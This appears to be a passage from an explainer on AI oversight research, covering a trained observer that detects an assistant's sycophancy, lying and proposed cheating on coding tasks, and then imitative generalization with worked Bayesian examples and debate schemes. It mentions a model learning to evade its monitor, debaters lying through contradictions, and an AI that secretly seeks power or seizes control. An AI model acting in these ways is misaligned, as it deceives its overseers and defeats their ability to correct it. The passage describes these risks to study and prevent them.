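- *What will the assistant do?* The researchers sampled five of the assistant's responses to a prompt, and another model wrote questions and answers about them. The observer had to answer before seeing any response.
- *Why did the assistant respond like that?* The researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to adopt a certain tone. The observer saw the response but not the instruction, and had to infer it.

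They then tested the observer on misbehaviour it had not been trained on. The tests covered giving in to a user's opinion, lying under pressure, proposing to cheat on coding tasks, making false claims, such as claiming to be human, and letting the model's own values distort a factual estimate.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant reports on itself | 0.877 |
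| Training the assistant to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's network, since larger models learned much less from the same data. Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming when asked directly (a score of 0.892), although the researchers don't know why.

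The study used one model with its written reasoning switched off, and only 40 examples of cheating on coding tasks. It tested yes-or-no questions, not the observer's free-form answers, and did not include models with hidden goals. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

### Questions without a computable answer

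All the observer's training answers came from the assistant's visible behaviour. An observer that had only learned to predict that behaviour would score as well as one that could report what the assistant knows. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* leaves open which of these the observer had learned. As with the two reporters in the vault, only cases whose answers the developers don't have would distinguish them.

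These helpers are also limited to questions about a model. Steinhardt hypothesizes that programs can express any *well-defined* question about overseeing a model. His hypothesis doesn't cover questions about the world that no experiment on the model can answer, such as whether a research plan is sound or whether a new drug will cause harm in twenty years.

For the mole, a program could test whether the model gives the same diagnosis when the photograph is darker. An activation oracle might reveal that the model internally classifies the mole as harmless, which would show that its diagnosis of cancer was dishonest. But if the model also internally classifies the mole as cancerous, neither helper can show the doctor whether the diagnosis is correct. To judge that, the doctor would need what the model learned from the billion records, in a form that a person can use.

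## Imitative generalization, step by step

Imitative generalization is a proposed way to give the doctor that knowledge. A search produces a set of notes, called $z$, that captures what can be learned from the billion records. People use the notes to judge new cases, and a model learns to imitate those people. Christiano proposed the idea in 2020 as "learning the prior". Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* and called it more of a research proposal than an algorithm because so many questions about it were still open.

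### From reading everything to reading notes

Suppose a government wants forecasts on questions about the next few years, and has a set of past questions whose outcomes it knows. Call the past questions $D$ and the new ones $D'$. If both sets are small, a person can read all of $D$, draw lessons from it and forecast each question in $D'$ without machine learning.

If $D'$ grows to a million questions, the person can forecast a random sample, and a model can learn to imitate those forecasts and handle the rest. The sample and the rest come from the same set, so the model's task is IID. The person still does the harder part of applying lessons from the past to a future that may be different. This also works when $D$ is large, as long as each new question depends on only a few past cases that the person can look up.

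Now suppose $D$ contains billions of cases and the person has time to read only a few pages. Those pages would have to let the person forecast as if they had read all of $D$. They might contain rules for extending trends, background assumptions, and estimates of important quantities, such as how many people each carrier of a disease infects.

In Christiano's proposal, a computer searches for these pages, looking for notes that people find plausible and that lead people to the right answers on past cases. Nobody has to know $D$ as a whole, because people can judge how plausible the notes are without seeing any data and can apply them to one past case at a time.

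One alternative is to train a network on $D$ and run it on $D'$, but several explanations may fit $D$ equally well. Which one the network learns depends on its prior, meaning what it treats as likely before it sees the data. This prior comes from details such as the network's architecture and training procedure. Barnes told Filan that there is no particular reason to believe it is a good one. In the vault example, it might favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Imitative generalization instead uses the human prior, which is how plausible people find a hypothesis before seeing the data.

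### The algorithm

Let $x$ be a case, such as a photograph, and $y$ a possible label for it. The algorithm needs two kinds of judgment from people:

- The *prior* of $z$ is how likely the notes are to be true, before seeing any data.
- The *likelihood* of $y$ is how likely that label is for $x$, if the notes are true.

Multiplying the likelihoods for every case in $D$ would give a number too small to work with, so the search adds their logarithms instead. A log probability is 0 for something certain and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks.

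People can't supply these judgments for every combination of notes and cases that the search tries. One model, $M_{\text{prior}}$, learns to predict people's log priors, and another, $M_L$, learns to predict their log likelihoods. The full procedure has six steps:

1. People judge how plausible some candidate notes are, and $M_{\text{prior}}$ trains on their judgments.
2. People read candidate notes and a case from $D$, then judge how likely a label is, taking the notes as true. $M_L$ trains on these judgments.
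3. A search looks for the notes $z^*$ with the highest value of

$$M_{\text{prior}}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} M_L(y \mid x, z)$$

4. As the search reaches new candidates, people judge some of those too, and both models train on the fresh judgments. This continues until the search settles on $z^*$.
5. People read $z^*$ and use it to label a random sample of cases from $D'$.
6. A final model, $M_{\text{test}}$, learns to imitate those labels, and then labels the rest of $D'$.

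$M_L$ has to predict what a person with the notes would say, even when that person would be wrong. Learning facts about $D$ would not help it do this, so information in $D$ can affect the final labels only through $z^*$.

$M_{\text{test}}$ is a human simulator by design, but the person it imitates has read $z^*$ and so ideally knows everything useful that a network could have learned from $D$. If the notes leave something out, the final model's answers will lack it too.

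The search goes through $D$ once, and people can consult the resulting $z^*$ for every later question. Barnes gives Filan the example of two debaters who disagree about whether to solve a physics problem using forces or conservation of energy. One may know only from experience that the energy approach gives the right answer more often. If $z^*$ includes guidance on when each approach works best, the debater can cite it instead of going through all the past problems again. Debate or amplification can also help people use notes that are too long to read.

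People are bad at stating probabilities such as "one in 160,000", so Barnes would ask them to compare two sets of notes, or two cases, and say which is more likely. A model can turn many such comparisons into scores, as reward models do in RLHF. The scores for priors and likelihoods then need a common scale, because the search adds them. If the comparisons understate differences in plausibility, the search will give the prior too little weight.

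### Why each model's task stays IID

Each of the three models is used on cases like the ones it trained on:

| Model | Trains on people's judgments of | Predicts their judgments of | What keeps the two alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_{\text{prior}}$ | Some of the candidate notes | Other notes that the search tries | Fresh judgments during the search |
| $M_L$ | Some cases from $D$, with candidate notes | Other cases from $D$, with similar notes | Fresh judgments during the search |
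| $M_{\text{test}}$ | A random sample of $D'$, with $z^*$ | The rest of $D'$, with $z^*$ | Random sampling |

Without the fresh judgments in step 4, the first two models would soon be scoring notes unlike those they were trained on. The search selects for high scores, so it would find notes that the models overrate, much as a model in training finds answers that its judge overrates. Asking people about those notes exposes the mistake, and the models then learn from it. $M_L$ only needs to be accurate for sets of notes close to the current candidate.

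An ordinary network could generalize wrongly from $D$ to $D'$ without anyone noticing. In this scheme, people do the generalizing by applying $z^*$ to new cases. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, which reconstructs the scheme in detail, describes the final network as only filling in the gaps between human predictions. Anyone who doubts one of its labels can give the case and $z^*$ to a person and compare the answers.

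IID training controls how good the answers are on average, but it can miss very rare failures. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and the final model labels another 100,000. If each of the model's answers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being disastrous, there is about a 90% chance that it gives no disastrous answers on the first 10,000 cases, and about a 63% chance that it gives at least one on the other 100,000. Developers would need other methods to find such failures, but without the notes they could not even tell whether a typical answer was good.

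### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and no guide to the breeds exists. They have a labelled set, $D$, in which every husky is on snow. Some of the huskies in the unlabelled set, $D'$, are on grass.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose $D$ contains 60 photographs and the search is considering three sets of notes. The first two describe every other breed in the same way and differ only on huskies:

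| What the notes say | Log prior | Log likelihood of $D$ | Score | Chance that a labeller gives a husky on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the lower half of the picture is white, it's a husky | −12 | −3 | −15 | 2% |
| A husky is a large, wolf-like dog | −5 | −3 | **−8** | 95% |
| A list of all 60 photographs and their labels | −40 | 0 | −40 | 10% |

With either of the first two sets, labellers give each correct label a probability of about 95%. The logarithm of 0.95 is about −0.05, so the total for all 60 labels is about −3. The snow rule and the wolf description therefore fit the photographs equally well. A network trained on $D$ might learn either one, and if it learned the snow rule, it would mislabel the husky on grass.

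People can distinguish them because they expect a breed's name to depend on the dog rather than the ground. The difference of 7 between the log priors means they find the wolf description about $e^7 \approx 1{,}100$ times as plausible as the snow rule. The search selects the wolf description, and labellers who read it give the husky on grass a 95% chance of being a husky. The final model trains on labels like this one, so its training data include huskies on grass.

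The memorised list fits $D$ perfectly, but before seeing the data, people would have no reason to expect that list over any other. It scores 3 points higher than the wolf description for fit but 35 points lower for plausibility. It also doesn't help the labeller with a new photograph, so they have to guess among ten breeds.

The list could still win if the scores were on different scales. For example, if the comparisons made every log prior a twelfth of its proper size, the list would score −3.33 and the wolf description −3.42.

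Data can also correct a bad prior. Suppose people had the first two priors the wrong way round, so that the snow rule led by 7 points. A labelled photograph of a husky on grass would take about 3.9 points off the snow rule and about 0.05 off the wolf description, so two such photographs in $D$ would put the wolf description ahead. The human prior therefore matters most where the data don't settle a question, and the data wouldn't correct a mistake there. If $D$ had no huskies on grass, people who believed the snow rule would label photographs of them wrongly, and the final model would reproduce the mistake.

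The method is meant for patterns too complicated for people to work out from the examples they have time to see. Labelling dog breeds doesn't need it, because guides to the breeds exist, and labellers without one could write their own by looking through the photographs. The method requires models that can imitate people's judgments well. With a weaker model, the results would depend on the model's limitations as well as on what people think.

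### The link to Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing data:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, h)}{P(D)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, the product covers every labelled case in $D$, and $P(D)$ is the overall probability of the labels, which is the same whichever hypothesis is true. The revised probability $P(h \mid D)$ is called the posterior. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that once $h$ is known, one label gives no further information about another. This is also what lets people consider one case at a time. In logarithms, the rule becomes

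$$\log P(h \mid D) = \log P(h) + \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, h) - \log P(D)$$

The first two terms on the right are the search's score. If each set of notes states a single hypothesis, $z^*$ is therefore the hypothesis that people should find most probable if they read all the data and reasoned perfectly. Statisticians call this the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) similarly interprets ordinary network training as a search for the single most probable setting of the network's parameters. On this view, imitative generalization differs from ordinary training mainly in whose prior it uses and whether people can read the result.

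Keeping only the best hypothesis discards any doubt about it. Suppose people had given the snow rule a log prior of −6 instead of −12. Its score would be −9, close behind the wolf description's −8. Ignoring the memorised list, the wolf description would have a posterior probability of 73% and the snow rule 27%. The right prediction for the husky on grass would then be

$$0.73 \times 0.95 + 0.27 \times 0.02 \approx 0.70$$

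but labellers who had read only the winning notes would still say 95%.

Barnes told Filan that the search is meant to find the best distribution over hypotheses, not just the single most probable hypothesis (the MAP estimate). The notes might give a range, for example that each carrier of a disease infects between two and three other people. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, the published descriptions are ambiguous about this, and the procedure as written can probably produce only a MAP estimate.

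### Notes that express uncertainty

If the notes describe a distribution, the score needs a different prior term. Let $q_z(h)$ be the probability that the notes $z$ give to hypothesis $h$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this is from another distribution, such as the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_z \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q_z}\left[\log q_z(h) - \log P(h)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{h \sim q_z}$ means an average over hypotheses, weighted by the probabilities in the notes. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The correct score is

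$$F(z) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q_z}\left[\log P(y_i \mid x_i, h)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(q_z \,\|\, P(h))$$

It rewards notes for fitting the data and penalises them for departing from the prior. To see why this leads to Bayes' rule, start with the divergence between the notes and the posterior, and replace $\log P(h \mid D)$ using the equation above:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(q_z \,\|\, P(h \mid D)) &= \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q_z}\left[\log q_z(h) - \log P(h \mid D)\right] \\
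&= \mathrm{KL}(q_z \,\|\, P(h)) - \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{h \sim q_z}\left[\log P(y_i \mid x_i, h)\right] + \log P(D) \\
&= \log P(D) - F(z)
\end{aligned}$$

Since $\log P(D)$ does not depend on the notes, raising the score always brings the notes closer to the posterior. Notes that match the posterior exactly have the highest possible score. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (Khan and Rue, 2021) gives the same proof with the signs reversed, so the best distribution has the lowest score.

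The appendix to Barnes's post makes this comparison with Bayesian updating but adds the KL term instead of subtracting it. This appears to be a slip, because adding the term would reward notes for being implausible. In the husky example, the KL term for notes that are certain of one hypothesis is $-\log P(h)$, which is 12 for the snow rule, 5 for the wolf description and 40 for the memorised list. Subtracting these gives the original scores of −15, −8 and −40, but adding them gives 9, 2 and 40, so the memorised list would win.

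### When the match is exact

With the correct sign, $z^*$ is exactly what people would believe after a perfect Bayesian update on $D$ if several conditions hold:

- The search can express the posterior as notes. *Variational Reformulation of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2014) states the general rule that this kind of search gives an exact answer if the posterior is among the candidates. A few pages of text can't describe every distribution.
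- The search finds the highest-scoring notes.
- The labels are independent of one another once the hypothesis is known.
- People's judgments are consistent probabilities, and the models predict them perfectly.
- The likelihood term averages the *logarithms* of the probabilities that the different hypotheses give.

People could easily break the last condition without noticing. Suppose the notes give two hypotheses an equal chance, and the correct label has a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Someone who reads the notes will naturally average the two probabilities and say 0.5, which has a logarithm of −0.69. But the formula averages the logarithms, which gives −1.20. Using people's answers would therefore give uncertain notes too high a score.

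When people label new cases in step 5, however, 0.5 is the right answer. An exact version would have to ask people for one kind of judgment during the search and a different kind in step 5.

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) studies the score that results from averaging the probabilities first. If one of the hypotheses is true, this score and Bayes' rule both converge on it as data accumulate. If none of them is quite right, Bayes' rule generally still puts almost all the probability on the best single hypothesis, whereas the score can keep a mixture of hypotheses that explain different parts of the data, and the mixture predicts better. Breaking the condition might therefore improve forecasts, but $z^*$ would no longer be the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes.

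Exact numbers in the notes raise a further difficulty. Khan and Rue point out that the score of a distribution over a continuous quantity falls without limit as the distribution narrows to a single point. If the notes put the number of people each carrier infects at *exactly* 2.4, to infinitely many decimal places, their score would be minus infinity. A range such as "between 2.3 and 2.5" avoids this. The problem does not arise in the husky example, where the hypotheses are separate and each has its own prior probability.

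### Why a model's own explanation is not enough

A model simply trained to label the cases and explain its reasoning could give an explanation that doesn't match the rule it uses, even if training rewarded correct labels and penalised explanations that people find implausible. For example, it could label huskies by looking for snow and explain that a husky is a large, wolf-like dog.

With the invented numbers, this model would score −3 for its labels and −5 for the plausibility of its explanation. A model that really based its labels on the dog would get the same total of −8. The two models would differ only on $D'$, where this model would miss huskies on grass while giving the same sensible explanation.

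Imitative generalization scores the notes by the labels people give when using them. If the notes describe a wolf-like dog, people look for a wolf-like dog in both $D$ and $D'$. People read the notes and apply them themselves, so the labels can't follow a different rule from the one the notes describe.

Using the notes also exposes false descriptions. Suppose 12 of the 60 photographs show huskies, and the notes describe a husky as a small dog with short legs and drooping ears. People who don't know the breeds might find this as plausible as the wolf description. But if it leads them to give the correct label a probability of only 5% on each husky, the log likelihood falls from −3 to about −38, and the search would reject the notes even though nobody found them suspicious.

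This test shows that people can make good predictions with the notes, but not that they understand the reasons for those predictions. Barnes pointed out to Filan that notes instructing people to copy the output of a large neural network would do very well on $D$. People would then again be trusting the network's generalisation from $D$ to $D'$. The human prior has to penalise such notes enough that notes putting the network's knowledge into a form people can examine score higher.

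## What stands in the way of imitative generalization

In the husky example, the winning notes fit in one sentence. Notes that captured what a model had learned from a billion medical records would be much harder to write, judge and use. Barnes thinks the core difficulty is representing the notes $z$ so that they can hold everything a network could learn, a search can find them, and people can understand them.

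### Notes in plain text

People can read text, but a computer has trouble searching over it. Developers train a neural network by calculating how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the score, then adjusting all the parameters at once. Words don't change by tiny amounts, so a computer searching over text has to try one wording after another.

Christiano's original post, *Learning the prior* (2020), suggests letting people guide the search. People write candidate notes or propose changes to the current ones, and a model learns to imitate their suggestions. The model represents each set of notes as a list of numbers, and the search runs over those numbers instead of the words. For this to work, people's suggestions must be fairly easy to imitate, and the search must be easier than training an ordinary network. Christiano finds both plausible, but warns that forecasts based on a few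 pages of notes would still be worse than those of someone who had practised on the past cases for years.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. It is probably easier to teach someone a dog breed with photographs than with a description, so Barnes suggests adding diagrams to the notes. But diagrams help because people are good at seeing. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs from text alone. The notes would have to explain how to go through each image pixel by pixel, calculate where the edges are, and use them to identify ears and tails. Sighted people might need equally laborious notes to understand how proteins fold.

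### A network with written labels

Alternatively, $z$ could be a neural network with annotations describing what its parts do. For example, neuron 327 might be annotated "detects dog ears" and the final neuron "detects huskies". A person runs the network on a new photograph, checks which parts respond and chooses a label. Even the blind person could do this. The search adjusts the network and the annotations together, and it can start from a network already trained on $D$, which will contain many useful features.

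The annotations may be wrong, however. Suppose one part of the network detects snow but is annotated as a husky detector. Every husky in $D$ is on snow, so people who trust this annotation will label $D$ as accurately as people with a correct one, and the likelihood term can't expose the mistake.

Barnes hopes that the human prior can rule out wrong annotations. The people who judge the plausibility of an annotation $z$ also see how the parts of the network connect. If the supposed husky detector responds to snow but not to ears, tail or coat, they can reject the annotation as implausible.

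This check can fail if other annotations are wrong. If the snow detector's annotation said "fluffy white coat", its connection to the husky detector would look sensible. To find the error, people would have to trace the detector back to the pixels or try the network on a picture of an empty snowfield, and they could not do this by hand for every part of a large network. Models such as the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues could help, but their descriptions are often vague or invented.

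About a year after his original post, Christiano had moved towards this form of $z$. He had first imagined a text much larger than a neural network, which another model would store and produce on demand. In a later comment, he argued that a network's parameters are already a compressed version of $D$. To compete with them, $z$ would need to be only about as large as they are, but it would probably have to resemble the network's structure. This seemed really hard to him, and he thought it might in some sense only restate the original problem.

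### Microscope AI

Imitative generalization with an annotated network resembles microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In microscope AI, developers train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without using the network directly. They therefore don't have to deploy anything like an agent, and they can look for concepts that would generalize badly before relying on them.

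In microscope AI, people extract something readable from a trained network, while imitative generalization searches only among readable candidates from the start. Both approaches fail if no readable object contains what the network has learned.

OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision networks respond to, is an early example of such an object. Barnes says the team behind it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart from exploring it. That is encouraging, but vision is an unusually favourable case because people can recognise what the images show. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if $z$ has to be the network's own parameters, imitative generalization may become a version of microscope AI.

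### Whether people can supply the prior

A reader of Barnes's post objected that people are very bad at judging how likely even simple statements are before seeing evidence, and that this is the main reason they need science. Barnes replied that nobody has a better prior than an amplified human (a person with helpers to consult). Amplified humans can use a network's prior if they decide it is better than their own, so in theory the scheme should do at least as well as ordinary training. She added that science mostly supplies data, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit the data.

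This is a good reason to prefer the human prior, but it doesn't show that the human prior is good enough. People would switch to the network's prior only where they recognised it was better. Someone with a confident but mistaken belief about moles would see no reason to switch.

The reader also asked how anyone could judge a long set of notes as a whole, since its claims may interact in complicated ways. Barnes answered that people can judge whether a particular change makes the notes more or less plausible without calculating a probability for the whole set. She was not sure how serious the problem would be in practice.

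### Similar claims and joint probabilities

*Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, 2022) explains why judging $z$ as a whole is difficult. It treats $z$ as a network that produces statements on request. Suppose the network produces four versions of the claim that a husky is a big, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and the claim that tomatoes are usually red. Each statement has a 90% chance of being true.

The four husky statements are almost certainly either all true or all false, so the chance that all four are true is still about 90%. Adding the unrelated tomato claim lowers this to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$. Treating all five as independent would give $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$.

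The error grows with the number of statements. A thousand versions of the husky claim should together have a log prior of about −0.1, but treating them as independent gives about −105. In the husky example, a difference of 7 in the log priors was enough to reject the snow rule, so an error this large would easily change which notes scored highest.

Sorting the statements into independent groups would help, but the groups lack clear boundaries. A network can move from a statement about huskies to one about tomatoes through many small changes of wording, with each statement closely related to the one before. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, in which a language model produced sentences intermediate between two others. They were almost always grammatical, and neighbouring sentences often kept the same topic. But neighbours could also contradict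 each other, and in one sequence "i can't do it" came directly before "i can do it". If $z$ included two contradictory statements as certainties, its probability would be zero, so the statements may need probabilities attached.

People usually cope with such problems by thinking about a few statements at a time. Irving hopes that something similar might work here, and calls this the *n-way assumption*: the probability of $z$ can be calculated from the probabilities of groups of $n$ statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be literally true. Consider two sets of three claims about one roll:

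| Claim A | Claim B | Claim C | Chance that any given pair is true | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 or 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1/4 | 0 |

Every claim has a 1/2 chance of being true, and for every pair there is a 1/4 chance that both are true, so someone who looked only at single claims and pairs could not tell the two sets apart. A dishonest debater could use the pairs to argue for the wrong total. Similar counterexamples exist for larger groups.

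The assumption might still be close enough to true to be useful. In an exchange with Irving in the same document, the safety researcher Rohin Shah worried that more capable models would eventually find deceptive arguments that exploit the gaps. Irving replied that this isn't inevitable. Computers round numbers, but in a well-designed calculation the errors stay within a known limit, and no adversary, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds it. Developers would need a similar limit for errors in the prior, and Irving was not sure the scheme would work.

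In a later comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving described two ways imitative generalization could still be safe. The probabilities of small groups might capture enough of the model's knowledge for the rest to fit within the safety margins. Otherwise, developers would have to get the model to report its knowledge honestly and restrict it to acting on the part people can interpret.

### When the notes are too long to read

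Christiano suggests that $z$ could be as large as a library. Two models would debate what to predict about a new case if everything in the library were true, and quote short passages to the judge. Few passages are likely to matter for any one case, so the judge could diagnose a mole by reading only those. But the judge would depend on the debaters to find the right passages, and a dishonest debater could still win with an obfuscated argument. If the judge used decomposition instead, an important passage could go unread because a sub-question was missing.

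Judging the plausibility of the whole library is harder. Shah proposed a debate that repeatedly splits the library in half. Suppose Alice says the library's probability is $10^{-30}$, the product of $10^{-13}$ for the first half and $10^{-17}$ for the second half if the first is true. Bob says the second figure should be $10^{-11}$, which makes the total $10^{-24}$. They then split the second half, and continue until they have narrowed their disagreement to one sentence.

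Irving objected that this seems to assume groups of two statements are enough. The probability of the last sentence depends on everything else in the library, which the judge can't read. Shah thought the debaters could handle this by quoting whatever was relevant, as in any other debate. Irving answered that neither he nor Shah could say what the transcripts would look like or whether a person could check them. He took this as evidence that a workable method might not exist, or might be hard to find.

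Each debate covers only a small part of $z$, which a debater could also exploit. Suppose there are 100 competing explanations of an epidemic, of which at most one can be right. In each debate, Alice gives the explanation being debated a 5% chance. Each estimate looks modest, but they add up to 500%. Irving calls this strategy lying "via normalization". To prevent it, imitative generalization would need a procedure that samples explanations from all over $z$, estimates the total and lowers the probabilities if they are too high. Irving thinks this would be a real addition to debate with cross-examination.

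Alice might also contradict herself in separate debates. In an example Irving takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if supply responds weakly. A model could support both policies if different people asked about them. Evan Hubinger, who published Irving's document, suggests letting Bob point out what Alice would have said about another question. This would expose a contradiction that fits into a short transcript, but not one spread across thousands of statements.

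### Notes that mislead their readers

The search favours notes that people find plausible, so it may select false but convincing ones. Asking people for new judgments corrects $M_{\text{prior}}$ when it mispredicts their opinions, but doesn't help when those opinions are mistaken.

A commenter on Christiano's post worried that $z$ might also contain patterns that no person could understand but that influenced the model making the predictions. Christiano replied that the model gains nothing from them, because it only imitates a person who has read $z$. But $z$ could still mislead that person.

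Misleading notes still have to produce the right labels for $D$, so they are most dangerous on questions that $D$ doesn't settle. Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrate this with the diamond in the vault. They assume that imitative generalization works technically and finds the $z$ that best helps people predict what the camera will show. This would answer their earlier objection that training a network may uncover knowledge much more efficiently than science can.

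The best model for predicting the video may not use familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "thief". People could then predict the whole video without being able to tell whether the diamond was still there. Christiano and his co-authors call this an ontology mismatch. The notes might also keep the word "diamond" but change its meaning, for example to "whatever makes the camera show a diamond". Readers might not notice, because predictions about the video would still be correct.

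The human prior should count against such a strange use of the word, but a large dataset can outweigh that prior. If the unfamiliar model improves the log likelihood by only 0.0001 per case, the total improvement over a billion cases is 100,000. People would need an extremely strong preference for the familiar model to outweigh that gain.

Christiano and his co-authors see some hope, because understanding a model may be easier than discovering it. They imagine aliens giving humanity the program that simulates our universe. Discovering its rules through science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but people who had the program might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. Christiano and his co-authors still want a method for showing that such a match is correct. Without one, people would have to train a reporter to answer questions about $z$, and that reporter could again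 be a human simulator.

### Whether the scheme adds safety

Another reader asked Barnes whether imitative generalization makes a system safer or only more capable, arguing that if people need amplification to use $z$, they could instead use amplification to look things up in $D$. Barnes replied that the two are hard to separate here because, without $z$, searching the data each time or discarding the model's answer limits what the system can do, while trusting the answer is a safety problem.

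Canavan and colleagues found failures in methods that use no labels or train on easier questions, which suggests that trusting these methods' answers is risky. If $z$ lets people answer more questions without such methods, it improves safety as well as capability.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a more ambitious safety benefit. They imagine an AI trained to make delicious cakes that becomes very intelligent, seizes power and forces people to give its cakes top marks forever. Imitative generalization might instead find instructions that let people, with AI assistance, make equally good cakes. Developers would get the AI's knowledge without training an agent that cares about the marks. But the most useful instruction might be to run an incomprehensible simulation, so people would also need to translate it into human concepts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu think much of the plan's difficulty lies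 in this translation.

The final model could be unsafe even if every label it learned from was good. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Shah's warning that a model might secretly seek power and imitate people only as a means to get it. Training and use are also never exactly IID, since a model might learn to track the date or recognise when developers can no longer change it. When another commenter asked whether small, deliberate changes to a picture would still fool an image classifier trained this way, Christiano said they would, for the same reason they fool existing classifiers.

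### Partial tests

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) tested a system that combines several parts of the scheme. A language model generates hypotheses in ordinary words, and the system weighs each one by its prior and its likelihood. For example, given the numbers 2, 8 and 16, such a system might generate both "even numbers" and "powers of two". Once Ellis had estimated the prior from human data, the system could predict people's judgments in problems about numbers and sets.

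This experiment tests a small version of the first step of imitative generalization (learning what people find plausible) and part of the third (searching for hypotheses written in words). Ellis measured success by how well the system predicted people's judgments. That is the right measure for $M_{\text{prior}}$, but the full scheme also has to answer new questions correctly. People can learn the concepts in this experiment from a few examples, so it doesn't show whether they can learn from notes what they could never have worked out from the data themselves.

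The OpenAI Microscope team's experience with dog breeds is closer to the fifth step, in which people use what a machine has found to judge new cases. But Barnes mentions it as an anecdote, without measurements or a comparison group. The first, second and sixth steps require a model that learns to predict human comparisons. Reward models in RLHF can do this, though the comparisons are usually between single answers, not whole bodies of knowledge.

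None of this work implements the whole scheme. In 2021, Barnes told Filan that no version she knew of seemed likely to work, and that the ones that would do roughly the right thing were completely impractical.
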